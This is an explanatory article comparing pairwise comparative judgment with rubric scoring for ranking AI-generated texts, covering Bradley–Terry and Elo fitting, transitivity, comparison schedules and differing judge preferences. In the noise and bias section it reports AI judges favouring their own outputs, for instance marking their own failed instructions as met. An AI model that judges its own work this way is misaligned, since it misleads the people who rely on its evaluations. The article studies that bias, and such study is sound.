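# Comparative judgment and rubric scoring of AI-generated text: when each recovers the true quality ordering

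## What do the two methods do, and what counts as the true ordering?

Comparative judgment and rubric scoring are two ways of ranking texts by quality. In comparative judgment, a judge reads two texts and chooses the better one, and a statistical procedure turns the choices from many pairs into a ranking. In rubric scoring, a judge reads one text at a time and scores it against written criteria or a described scale, and the evaluator then averages or adds the scores. The judge may be a person or an AI model. Researchers and AI companies use both methods to rank AI-generated texts, and they use those results to rank the systems that wrote them.

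Both methods are older than AI. L. L. Thurstone introduced comparative judgment in 1927, and in 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model that analysts still commonly use to turn pairwise choices into scores. *Is GPT-4 Alone Sufficient for Automated Essay Scoring?* (2024) sketches this history. Rubric scoring comes from examinations. Cambridge began to give numerical marks in 1792, and marking schemes with written criteria followed.

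### Three answers, two rankings

Suppose a tenant asks an AI system how to get a deposit back from a landlord, in at most 100 words. The system writes three answers. Answer A covers every step, including some for unusual tenancies, in 180 words of dense prose. Answer B gives the main steps plainly and stays within the limit. Answer C is shorter and easier still, but leaves out a deadline. One judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 on three criteria:

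| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.00 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.67 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.33 |

The rubric ranking is A, B, C. Ten other judges then pick the better answer in each pair. B beats A by 7 votes to 3, B beats C by 6 to 4, and C beats A by 6 to 4. That gives B 13 wins out of 20, C 10 and A 7, so the pairwise ranking is B, C, A. The Bradley–Terry model gives each item one score and calculates the chance that one item beats another from the difference between their scores. It produces the same order here because the judges compared every pair equally often.

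The best answer under one method can be the worst under the other, even when the arithmetic is correct. Which ranking to believe depends on which ordering each method converges to as judgments accumulate, and whether the evaluator wanted that ordering.

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Kendall's tau is calculated by subtracting the number of pairs the rankings put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, then dividing by the total number of pairs. The two rankings above agree only that B is better than C and disagree on the other two pairs, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. Spearman's coefficient uses the change in each item's rank, d, and for n items without ties equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). A falls two places while B and C each rise one, so the squares add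 up to 6 and the coefficient is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. Because the two coefficients can differ for the same rankings, a reported value is hard to interpret unless the coefficient is named.

### Four choices that studies often change together

The two methods in the example differed in four ways, any of which could have caused the reversal. The ten judges compared answers with each other and went by overall impression, while the single judge scored the answers one by one on separate criteria. The ten judges also made thirty choices in total, compared with the single judge's nine scores. Finally, the choices were combined by counting wins and the scores by averaging.

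Comparative methods usually rely on overall impression. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) treats comparison and overall impression as separate dimensions, but its materials from English school exams show the usual pairing. The ordinary mark scheme has a criterion for vocabulary, sentence structure, spelling and punctuation, with four levels of four marks each. For the pairwise task, experienced markers were asked to make "holistic and intuitive" judgments and told that gut reaction was fine.

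That pairing isn't required, though. In the *Open Rubric System* (2026), an AI judge uses a rubric to compare two answers, once in each presentation order, and the system declares a winner only if both runs agree. In *SoK*, a survey of ways to grade legal answers, Nagl (2026) describes a test on four US law-school exams in which an AI judge had the professor's rubric. Comparing the scripts in pairs did no better than scoring them one at a time. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) compiles a rubric once, for use in both kinds of judgment.

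An absolute score can also be an overall impression. In *WildBench* (2024), a benchmark built on real users' requests, GPT-4-Turbo consults a checklist and lists an answer's strengths and weaknesses, then gives the whole answer one score from 1 to 10. A judge who scores every criterion may consider them one at a time or all together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tried both with AI judges and kept the one-at-a-time version as its main method because of the halo effect, in which a general impression of a text affects the score on each criterion.

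The difference in the number of judgments is easier to overlook. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, examined 150 school essays that earlier studies had ranked in several ways. In the two comparative exercises, each essay took part in about 13 or 14 comparisons on average, whereas an exam board typically has one examiner mark an essay once. They argue that comparative judgment is a form of multiple marking with a very simple mark scheme and a statistical model applied to the results. Crediting pairwise comparison with gains that came from the extra judgments and the model makes for an unfair test of the two methods.

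The method of combining scores can also change the winner, even when every score stays the same. Suppose system X scores 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1 on five prompts, and system Y scores 5, 5, 5, 5 and 10. X wins on four of the five prompts, but Y has the higher average, 6 against 5. In *Better than Average*, Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021) took existing scores from 296 evaluations of language systems and combined them by the mean, by the median and by a Bradley–Terry model fitted to which system scored higher on each item. The choice of method changed which systems came out best in about 30% of the evaluations. The scores came from automatic metrics, so inconsistent judging did not cause the disagreement. Peyrard and colleagues recommend the pairwise model because a few extreme items can sway an average. That is good advice if the extreme scores are quirks of the metric, but the average is the better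 guide if X's score of 1 reflects a serious failure.

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged AI-written legal work that came in three built-in levels of quality. They filled in itemised rubrics on some tasks and said which of two pieces they preferred on others. The pairwise rankings matched the built-in order with an average Spearman correlation of 0.908, compared with 0.150 for the rubric rankings, from almost the same number of judgments (1,530 and 1,539). But the pairwise method combined comparison, overall impression and the Bradley–Terry model, while the rubric method combined itemised criteria, absolute scores and plain averages. The result is therefore strong evidence about the two methods as a whole, but much weaker evidence about comparison itself.

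### Candidates for the true ordering

Yang and colleagues instructed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write at an excellent, a good or an intermediate level, which gave them a known order to check both methods against. They built the order themselves because they had no better standard. They point out that each method is itself a definition of quality, so neither can serve as the standard for the other. Earlier studies relied on agreement among judges, on outside indicators such as exam marks, or, like theirs, on differences in quality that the researchers had built in. All three are stand-ins, usually for one of four things.

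The true ordering can come from a **checkable fact**. The tenant asked for at most 100 words, which a program can count. B and C pass, and A fails. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses this kind of standard. Its test set, IFEval, has 541 prompts with instructions that software can verify, such as "no commas". The resulting order is indisputable but narrow, because a word count doesn't measure whether the advice would get the deposit back.

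**An expert's verdict.** One housing lawyer might well put A first, as the only complete answer, while another might not. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that when five markers each gave physics essays an overall mark out of 100, the average Spearman correlation between two markers' rankings was just 0.054. Averaging over a panel can make the verdict much more reliable. Nagl cites a 1968 study of 17 US law professors in which one professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58 and the average of all 17 had 0.96, on a scale where 1 means no measurement error. An expert verdict may therefore be close to random or fairly stable, depending on how many experts contribute to it. It can also contradict a score based on the experts' own criteria. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, an AI judge with an examining committee's criteria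 and model solution gave three AI-written legal judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee itself had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

One definition of the true ordering ranks answers by how much good they do their readers on average. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) shows that evaluators who average ratings are implicitly estimating this quantity, and that the estimate is sound only if the ratings behave like amounts of benefit that are comparable across judges.

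If the true ordering is defined by **majority preference**, the best answer is the one that more people would choose, however small the margin. Public voting sites come closest to measuring this.

The last two sound alike but can give opposite orderings. Suppose the ten people who compared A with B are the readers. Seven have ordinary tenancies and get one more unit of benefit each from B. Three have unusual tenancies and would lose their deposits without a step that A includes, so A is better for them by five units each. B wins the vote by 7 to 3, but A does more good in total, by 15 units to 7. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky similarly point out that a system whose texts win more than half of their comparisons may still be the less preferred system if it sometimes fails catastrophically.

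For this prompt, A ranks last by word count, ahead of B by the lawyer's judgment and by average benefit, and behind B by majority vote. A method that recovered the majority's order perfectly would get the order by average benefit wrong, and more votes would only strengthen the evidence for that wrong order. We can ask whether a method finds the true ordering only after specifying which ordering counts as true. From here on, "the intended ordering" means the ranking by the quality that the evaluator set out to measure.

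### Noise, bias and what a repeated result proves

Judgments can miss the intended ordering because of noise or bias. Noise is error that varies from judgment to judgment, as when one judge overlooks the missing deadline in answer C and the next one spots it. Averaging independent judgments reduces the typical error from noise in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, so four times as many judgments halve it. Bias is error that pushes the same way each time. If every judge mistakes length for thoroughness, answer A gains an advantage that averaging more judgments won't reduce.

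AI judges are biased toward their own writing. Pombal and colleagues found this bias on IFEval under pairwise comparison, direct scoring and yes-or-no criteria, and it was most severe under pairwise comparison. It persisted even though every criterion was a matter of fact. Qwen 3 235B was about 30% more likely to wrongly mark a failed instruction as met in its own answers than in an unrelated model's. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems whose criteria are software tests, the same gap was more than 50% for six of the twelve judges. The format can also affect how much a bias distorts a ranking. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant but attractive features to weaker texts, and AI judges' pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores.

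The distinction also applies to whole rankings. Reliability is how closely fresh judgments would reproduce a ranking, and validity is how well the ranking reflects the quality it was meant to measure. Noise lowers reliability, but bias can ruin validity while leaving reliability unchanged or even raising it. For example, a judge that always picks the longer text will return the same ranking every time. Walland and Benton treat reliability as necessary for validity but not sufficient. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) goes further for AI judges, proving that reliability and validity, as it defines them, place no bound on each other. In practice, a judge whose single verdicts are erratic but lean the right way can produce a dependable ranking after enough of them, but a final ranking that changes with every fresh set of judges is not a useful measure.

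What the evaluator is ranking matters just as much. To rank three answers correctly, the judges have to get those three answers right, but a ranking of the systems that wrote them pools verdicts over many prompts, so mistakes about individual texts can cancel out. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured agreement at both levels by having five AI judges decide 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous systems. On single comparisons, the judges agreed only weakly with the human vote, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.22 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On the ranking of the nine systems, Kendall's tau with the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, depending on the judge.

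Nine systems form 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means that two pairs are in the wrong order, and a tau of 0.17 means that fifteen are. A random ranking would get about eighteen wrong. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of only 0.30 but still reached a tau of 0.89 on the systems, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reached 0.17. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of systems on which the human votes gave a clear result. With 25 verdicts per pair, Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the human result on 22 of them. Luna failed to do so on 16, even with the largest samples available, up to 100 verdicts per pair. This is roughly the pattern to expect if Flash-Lite's errors are mostly noise, which averages out over many verdicts, and Luna's are mostly bias, which does not. Some of Luna's failures, however, may be pairs that it found too close to call. The standard throughout is the majority of Arena voters, so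 the figures show how far Luna's preferences are from theirs, but not whose judgment was better.

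## When do pairwise preferences converge on one ordering?

Extra votes remove noise from a pairwise ranking. The order that remains depends on how consistent the win probabilities are across pairs, which pairs the judges compared, and how the analyst turned wins into scores. In the best case, every reasonable method gives the same order, but in the worst case the order depends on the schedule of comparisons, however many votes the judges cast.

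### From choices to scores

Thurstone's model of 1927 describes a judge whose impressions vary. Each text has a fixed quality, but the judge perceives it with a random error that follows the normal (bell-shaped) curve, and picks whichever text seems better at that moment. If a and b are the qualities of texts A and B, and each error is independent with standard deviation s, then

P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b) / (s√2)),

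where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Bradley and Terry's model uses the logistic curve instead:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

Under this formula, A wins 50% of the time when the scores are equal, about 73% when its score is 1 higher, 88% when it is 2 higher, and about 95% when it is 3 higher. With suitable scaling, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, so the choice between them rarely affects a ranking. Both models also make the stronger assumption that score gaps add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then under the Bradley–Terry model A must beat C 88% of the time.

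To estimate the scores, the analyst finds the values that make the observed choices most probable. The quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood, a sum over all comparisons:

log L = Σ log [1 / (1 + e^(−(winner's score − loser's score)))].

If A wins 73 of 100 comparisons with B, the sum is greatest when A's predicted chance of winning is 73%, which takes a gap of ln(73/27), or 0.99. Only the gaps between scores affect the predictions, so analysts usually make the scores add up to zero. With more than two items, the best scores make each item's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. In the tenancy example, where B had 13 wins, C had 10 and A had 7, the fitted scores are 0.42, 0 and −0.42. They imply that B beats A 70% of the time, and that B beats C and C beats A 60% of the time, almost exactly as the ten judges voted.

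The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, estimates the same scores one result at a time. If the winner had a predicted chance p of winning, the winner's rating rises by η(1 − p) and the loser's falls by the same amount, where η is a step size the operator chooses. Upsets therefore move the ratings more than expected wins do. Recent results count for more than old ones, which suits chess because players' skill changes. Chatbot Arena's scores look like Elo ratings but are calculated differently. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) explains that the site's current code treats the systems as unchanging, fits the Bradley–Terry model with equal weight on old and new votes, and rescales the scores to Elo's scale. On that scale, a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, so a Bradley–Terry gap of 1 is about 174 points.

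### Results that no finite scores can fit

The likelihood does not always have a maximum. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, describe two obstacles, one of which is a gap in the comparison schedule. If judges compare legal answers only with legal answers and medical answers only with medical answers, adding 5 to the score of every legal answer changes none of the predictions. Even with unlimited votes, we can't tell whether the best legal answer is better than the best medical one. Some chain of comparisons has to link every item to every other.

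The other obstacle is an item that never loses. If A wins all ten of its comparisons with B, a gap of 3 between their scores gives that record a probability of 62%, a gap of 5 gives it 94%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.95%. A larger gap always fits better, so no finite estimate is best. The same happens when a whole group of items never loses to the rest. Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957 proved that a unique finite solution exists exactly when, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

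Analysts can keep the scores finite by capping them, but then the cap determines how far ahead an unbeaten item appears. This does little harm if only the order matters, since an item that beat every other item belongs first. Capping matters more when two unbeaten items were never compared with each other, because the votes contain no information about which is better.

### If the Bradley–Terry model holds

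If the comparisons link all the items and the true chances of winning follow the adding-up rule, the fit is consistent, meaning that the estimated scores converge on the true ones as votes accumulate. An uneven schedule does not change the scores they converge on, because every chain of comparisons between two items implies the same gap in score.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the rule is guaranteed to hold if, for each prompt, the collector draws the winning text from one pool and independently draws the losing text from another. They warn that the model may be wrong when the preferred text is an edited version of the rejected one, because the two are far from independent.

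Consistency guarantees the right order only as the number of comparisons grows without limit. How many it takes in practice depends on the margin, which is the score gap between two items, and on connectivity, which is how well the comparisons tie the items together. Smaller margins require far more comparisons. If A beats B 73% of the time, about ten votes bring the risk of a wrong majority down to roughly 5%, but if A wins only 51% of the time, it takes about 6,800.

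The error in an estimated quality gap depends on how the comparisons connect the texts. Suppose judges compare 20 texts of similar quality in a chain, each with the next. The estimated gap between the first and last texts contains the errors of all 19 links, so its typical error is √19, or about 4.4, times that of one link. If the judges instead compare 19 of the texts with the twentieth, there are still 19 links, but any two texts are at most two links apart, so the typical error is at most about 1.4 times that of one link. In either design, lopsided comparisons are less informative. By Bong and Rinaldo's formula, the information that a vote adds about a gap is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.05 when one side wins 95% of the time.

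Random pairing works well because it links items through many chains of comparisons. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) shows that the number of random comparisons needed to rank n items grows roughly as n log n. For 100 texts, n log n is about 460, compared with 4,950 possible pairs, but the theory doesn't specify the constant that multiplies n log n. With far fewer than 460 comparisons, some texts are likely to have no link to the rest.

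Pukdee and colleagues combined the two factors in a bound on the share of pairs that a fitted model orders correctly. In their simulations, a schedule designed for better connectivity raised accuracy only when the margins were already large enough. They also trained reward models, which learn from pairwise choices to score answers, on 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets, and tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback. SHP had the smallest margins but by far the best connectivity to the test data, and the model trained on it ordered 78.4% of test pairs correctly. HH-RLHF had larger margins and about a fifth of the connectivity, and its model reached 74.0%. The model trained on UltraFeedback did best, at 82.2%, but it had the advantage of being tested on data from the same source. These results illustrate the theory, but four datasets are too few to separate the effect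 of connectivity from that of other differences between them.

### If only the order is consistent

Real judgments need not follow the adding-up rule. A judge might pick the better text 60% of the time, whether the difference is slight or enormous. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time, but A wins only 60%. No set of scores can reproduce all three win rates, but the order is still clearly A, B, C.

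Such a judge satisfies **strong stochastic transitivity**, which means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two rates. A better item then does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. If the judges compare all pairs equally often, the better item's average win rate is at least as high as the worse item's, so ranking by win rate recovers the order.

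Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) prove in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that the Bradley–Terry fit also recovers this ordering, as does Elo in the long run if its steps shrink. The proof relies on the requirement that each item's predicted wins match its actual wins. When pairing is uniform, all items face the same pool, so an item with score x has a predicted win rate equal to the average of 1/(1 + e^(−(x − y))) over every score y in the pool. That average rises with x, so items with higher win rates get higher scores, even though the predicted probabilities for individual pairs are wrong.

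This result depends on uniform pairing. Tang and colleagues give an example with five items, numbered from best to worst. Item 2 would beat item 3 in 60% of comparisons and does at least as well as item 3 against every other item, but the judges compare only four pairs: 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 4 with 5, and 3 with 5. Item 3 beats item 5 in 99% of comparisons, which puts it 4.60 points above item 5. Item 2 is linked to item 5 only through item 4. It beats item 4 in 70% of comparisons, and item 4 beats item 5 in 51%, which puts item 2 only 0.89 points above item 5. Item 2 would also beat item 5 in 99% of direct comparisons, but the judges never compare the two. Even with unlimited votes, the fit ranks item 3 far above item 2.

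Public rankings pair systems unevenly. In about 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena, Tang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between the ratings of the two systems in a match, so strong systems tended to meet strong opponents. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) weights each Arena vote by the inverse of its pair's share of the votes, which makes every compared pair count equally. This correction is sensible when the votes cover every pair, but it can't supply results for pairs with no votes, and it magnifies the noise in pairs with few votes.

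**Weak stochastic transitivity** requires less: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least half the time. An order still exists in which every item beats those below it, but win rates may not find it. Take three systems with these chances of winning:

| System | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Opponents beaten by a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
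| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 2 |
| B | 45% | – | 95% | 0.70 | 1 |
| C | 45% | 5% | – | 0.25 | 0 |

Figures like these could arise if C's answers are nearly copies of B's with an error added. Judges easily spot the error when they compare C with B, but most miss it when they compare C with A, whose answers are very different.

A beats each rival more often than not, but B has the highest average win rate because it beats C so often. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley–Terry scores are 1.33 for B, 0.89 for A and 0 for C. These scores imply that B beats A 61% of the time, but the true figure is 45%. More votes would only make B's lead look more certain. Removing C from the pool would put A ahead without any change in A or B.

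Counting majorities ranks A first, B second and C third. This is Copeland's method, which gives an item one point for each opponent it beats in more than half of their comparisons. Under weak stochastic transitivity, it always recovers the order if no pair is exactly tied and each pair has enough votes to reveal its majority. When one item in a pair is preferred 55% of the time, reducing the risk of a wrong majority to 5% takes about 270 votes.

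Despite its name, the "Copeland counting algorithm" in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) counts the comparisons an item wins, not the opponents it beats, so it would put B first. Its guarantees need neither the Bradley–Terry model nor any form of stochastic transitivity, but only because the target ordering ranks items by average win rate.

The conflict can arise even when every judge has a perfectly consistent ranking. In an example from *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024), two voters rank the items A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. C beats each rival by 3 votes to 2, but A beats B by 5 to 0, so A wins seven individual comparisons to C's six. Elo therefore puts A first.

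Both answers are computed correctly, but they measure different things. If the intended ordering is majority preference in direct comparisons, the majority count is right and the Bradley–Terry fit is wrong. If the evaluator wants the system most likely to beat a random rival from the pool, the right measure is the average win rate (the Borda score). The Bradley–Terry fit also ranks systems by this score when judges have different tastes and every pair is compared equally often.

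### What the fit returns when the model is wrong

Pukdee and colleagues work out what the Bradley–Terry fit recovers when no set of scores matches the true probabilities. Maximising the likelihood turns out to be the same as minimising

Σ w × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))],

where the sum runs over pairs, p is the true chance that one item beats the other, q is the chance that the scores imply, and w is the share of comparisons that went to that pair. The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. With enough data, then, the analyst gets the closest Bradley–Terry model, and "closest" gives the most weight to the pairs that judges compared most often.

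Their simulation compared two sets of preferences with the same closest Bradley–Terry model, one that followed the model and one that did not. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to about 131,000, the fitted scores approached the same target in both sets. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points where the model was right, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 where it was wrong.

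The final ratings depend partly on the schedule, because the schedule sets the weights. In the table above, B finishes 2.7 points ahead of A if judges never compare A with B, but A finishes 0.2 ahead of B if they never compare A with C. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* that whenever the gaps fail to add up, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. Their proof uses schedules with exactly one path between any two items, so each rating is a sum of gaps along a path, and different paths give different sums. Any fixed schedule that links all the items still produces a unique final rating. An evaluator could therefore repeat a study on the same schedule, get the same ranking each time and never notice that the ratings depend on the schedule.

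When the true preferences form a cycle, the ordering can depend entirely on which pairs the judges compare. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If the judges compare all pairs equally often, the three items tie. If they skip the pair C and A, the order is A, B, C. Skipping A and B gives B, C, A, and skipping B and C gives C, A, B.

Some popular benchmarks use such a schedule. AlpacaEval has an AI judge compare every system with one fixed baseline, so any two other systems are compared only indirectly. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared 20 systems with one another and found that the ranking changed with the choice of baseline. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the pairs raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.950 to 0.964 and Kendall's tau from 0.821 to 0.863. The gain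 is modest, but using all the pairs also removes the need to choose a baseline arbitrarily.

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets, seven from games such as chess and tennis and one from Chatbot Arena, and rejected it on all eight. For the Arena votes, their standard test found no violation, and they rejected the model only with a second test designed for dense data. A more flexible rating system that can represent cycles also predicted the next vote no better than Elo, with an average loss of 0.6611 against 0.6607 (lower is better). With 1.5 million votes, a test can detect departures too small to matter. The Bradley–Terry model is strictly false for Chatbot Arena, but the votes seem to depart from it only slightly.

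The model can also fit very badly when preferences contain no cycles, as in the table above. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) splits preferences into a linear part, which scores can explain, and a cyclic part, which they can't. Any cyclic part means that the model is wrong, but actual cycles appear only when that part outweighs the linear one.

Evaluators can check for misfit by holding back some comparisons. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) fits the model to one part of an AI judge's verdicts and tests whether it predicts the rest worse than each pair's own win rate does. According to the paper, evaluators should not read the result as a true order if the misfit persists after the proposed correction.

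### How often judgments go round in circles

If coin flips decided the three pairwise comparisons among three systems, the verdicts would form a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are circular. Rates for AI judges range from below 1% to nearly 25%. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-4-Turbo gave circular verdicts on 4% of instructions when the three systems differed clearly in quality and on 8% when they were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23% regardless of which systems it compared, close to the rate for coin flips. Position bias explained some but not all of the cycles.

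Both judges are much weaker than current models. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) concludes from earlier work that weaker judges produce more cycles, so the newest judges may produce fewer.

A low average rate of circular triples can hide inconsistent judgments on individual prompts. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four AI judges compare summaries by eight systems of each of 30 documents. On coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were circular. Across all four criteria, however, between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. That range is less alarming than it looks, because eight summaries form 56 triples and a document counts if even one is circular. But on the worst document, with Mistral-Small as judge, 30% of triples were circular, more than coin flips would produce on average.

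Gupta and Kumar removed the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible, but the resulting rankings agreed with the human ranking no better overall than rankings by plain win rate. For each of the four judges, win rates and Bradley–Terry scores agreed equally well with the human ranking. A low cycle rate did not guarantee a good ranking either. Fewer than one in twenty of Mistral-Small's triples were circular, but its ranking of the eight systems had a Kendall's tau of only 0.07 with the human ranking.

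*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found that when AI judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing, they were more accurate but their choices were less transitive.

Many cycles are probably noise between texts of similar quality. A judge that picks at random between three equally good texts will produce cycles, but the underlying chances of winning are all 50%, which doesn't violate transitivity. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) offers some support for this. The study compared political-science texts using JEV, an AI model that gives a probability with each choice. When that probability was between 0.50 and 0.70, swapping the order of the two texts changed the winner in 11% of pairs. When it was above 0.95, swapping the order changed the winner in none of the 12,103 pairs.

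The same study compared 80 responses in every possible pair and found 639 cycles among 82,160 triples, or 0.8%. Weak stochastic transitivity held in 98.4% of the triples it tested, but the strong form held in only 80.2%. The guarantee for win rates and Elo depends on the strong form, so it does not apply to about a fifth of these triples. The ranking can still be right, because the errors may be small or cancel out over a large pool. The texts were apparently not AI-generated, so the rates may differ for the answers that AI benchmarks compare.

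Cycles are rare between whole systems. Xu and colleagues found none among their 20 systems when the judge compared each pair of answers in both orders. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applied majority-based methods to 33,000 human-judged conversations from Chatbot Arena. The rankings mostly matched the site's Elo ratings, and the one cycle it describes involved three systems near the bottom. Pooling over many prompts evidently removes most cycles, but it doesn't make the gaps between systems additive, which is why Xu and colleagues' rankings still depended on the baseline.

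Some cycles, though, remain however many judgments are averaged. Suppose one judge ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by 2 votes to 1. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, 2026) point out that a model with one score per system can't represent this kind of cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if people's rankings were random, the chance of at least one majority cycle would approach certainty as the number of responses grew. Real judges agree far more than random rankings would, which helps explain why cycles between systems are much rarer than the theorem might suggest.

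When majorities form a cycle, one option is to identify a top tier instead of a full ranking. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) proposes choosing among the systems at random, with probabilities set so that no rival would beat the random choice more than half the time. The systems with a positive probability form the top tier. In the three-judge cycle, A, B and C would each get a probability of one third. If one system beats every other by a majority, as A does in the table above, it gets a probability of 1 and is the only system in the top tier.

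## What do pairwise votes add up to when judges want different things?

When A beats B in 60% of comparisons, the judges may all slightly prefer A but sometimes choose B by mistake, or 60% of them may always prefer A while the other 40% always prefer B. The Bradley–Terry model describes the first situation, but the second produces the same 60% split, and analysts fit the model to both.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved what the fit produces when judges differ. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as the judge's taste, income or reading of the instructions. If judges compare every pair equally often, then as votes accumulate the fitted scores put the items in order of Borda score, or average win rate:

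Borda(i) = Σ P(i beats j) / (n − 1).

The sum runs over the other n − 1 items, and P(i beats j) is the chance that a randomly drawn judge prefers i to j.

The proof is the one that links win rates to scores under uniform pairing. The fit matches each item's predicted wins to its actual wins, so an item with a higher win rate gets a higher score. This holds even if the judges have different tastes or their preferences are not transitive.

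*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI training combines people's conflicting preferences, traces the theorem's matching of predicted and actual wins to Zermelo's work of 1929. It also points out that the theorem requires a separate, freely adjustable score for each item. Public rankings of systems meet that condition, but a reward model scores every text with one shared set of parameters, so it can rank one answer above another even when every judge prefers the second.

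If judges always pick the item they value more, an item's Borda score is the share of the pool that it beats for each judge, averaged over the judges. The score depends on how many rivals each judge values less than the item, but not on how much less.

### When the majority's choice does less good

Suppose 60% of judges get slightly more benefit from A than from B, and the other 40% get no benefit from A at all:

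| Share of judges | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0 | 0.9 | A |
| 40% | 0.0 | 1.0 | B |
| All (average) | 0.60 | 0.94 | A, by 60 to 40 |

Suppose 60% of judges value item A at 1.0 and item B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1.0. A's average value is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60, and B's is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.94. If every judge votes for the item they value more, A wins 60% of the votes, and its Bradley–Terry score is higher than B's by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Out of every 100 judges, choosing A over B gives 60 of them an extra 0.1 each, 6 units in all, while the other 40 lose 1 unit each, 40 in all.

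In a more concrete example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains an admissions chatbot on its customers' votes. Most of those customers come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but may deprive poorer students of their best way to pay for college.

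Pairwise votes alone cannot always show which option judges value more on average, however the votes are analyzed. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations of judges. A is worth 0 to everyone in both. In the first, B is worth 3 to half the judges and −1 to the rest, an average of 1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. Both populations split their votes 50–50, so any method that uses only these votes must return the same answer for both, although B is better on average in the first and worse in the second.

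Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that votes recover the order by average benefit if judges' departures from an item's average value follow the same distribution for every item and are independent from one item to the next. The distribution must also meet a mild technical condition, which the normal and uniform distributions do. The first two conditions are plausible when judges differ only through scattered quirks. They fail in the table, where A's value varies ten times as much as B's and the judges who like A more like B less.

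Hesitation among judges can also help. If A's supporters barely notice a difference of 0.1, they might pick A only 75% of the time. A would then get 45% of the votes and B would win, which is the right result by average benefit. Random errors are a nuisance when judges agree, but here they partly reflect how strong each preference is, because judges make more errors when they care less.

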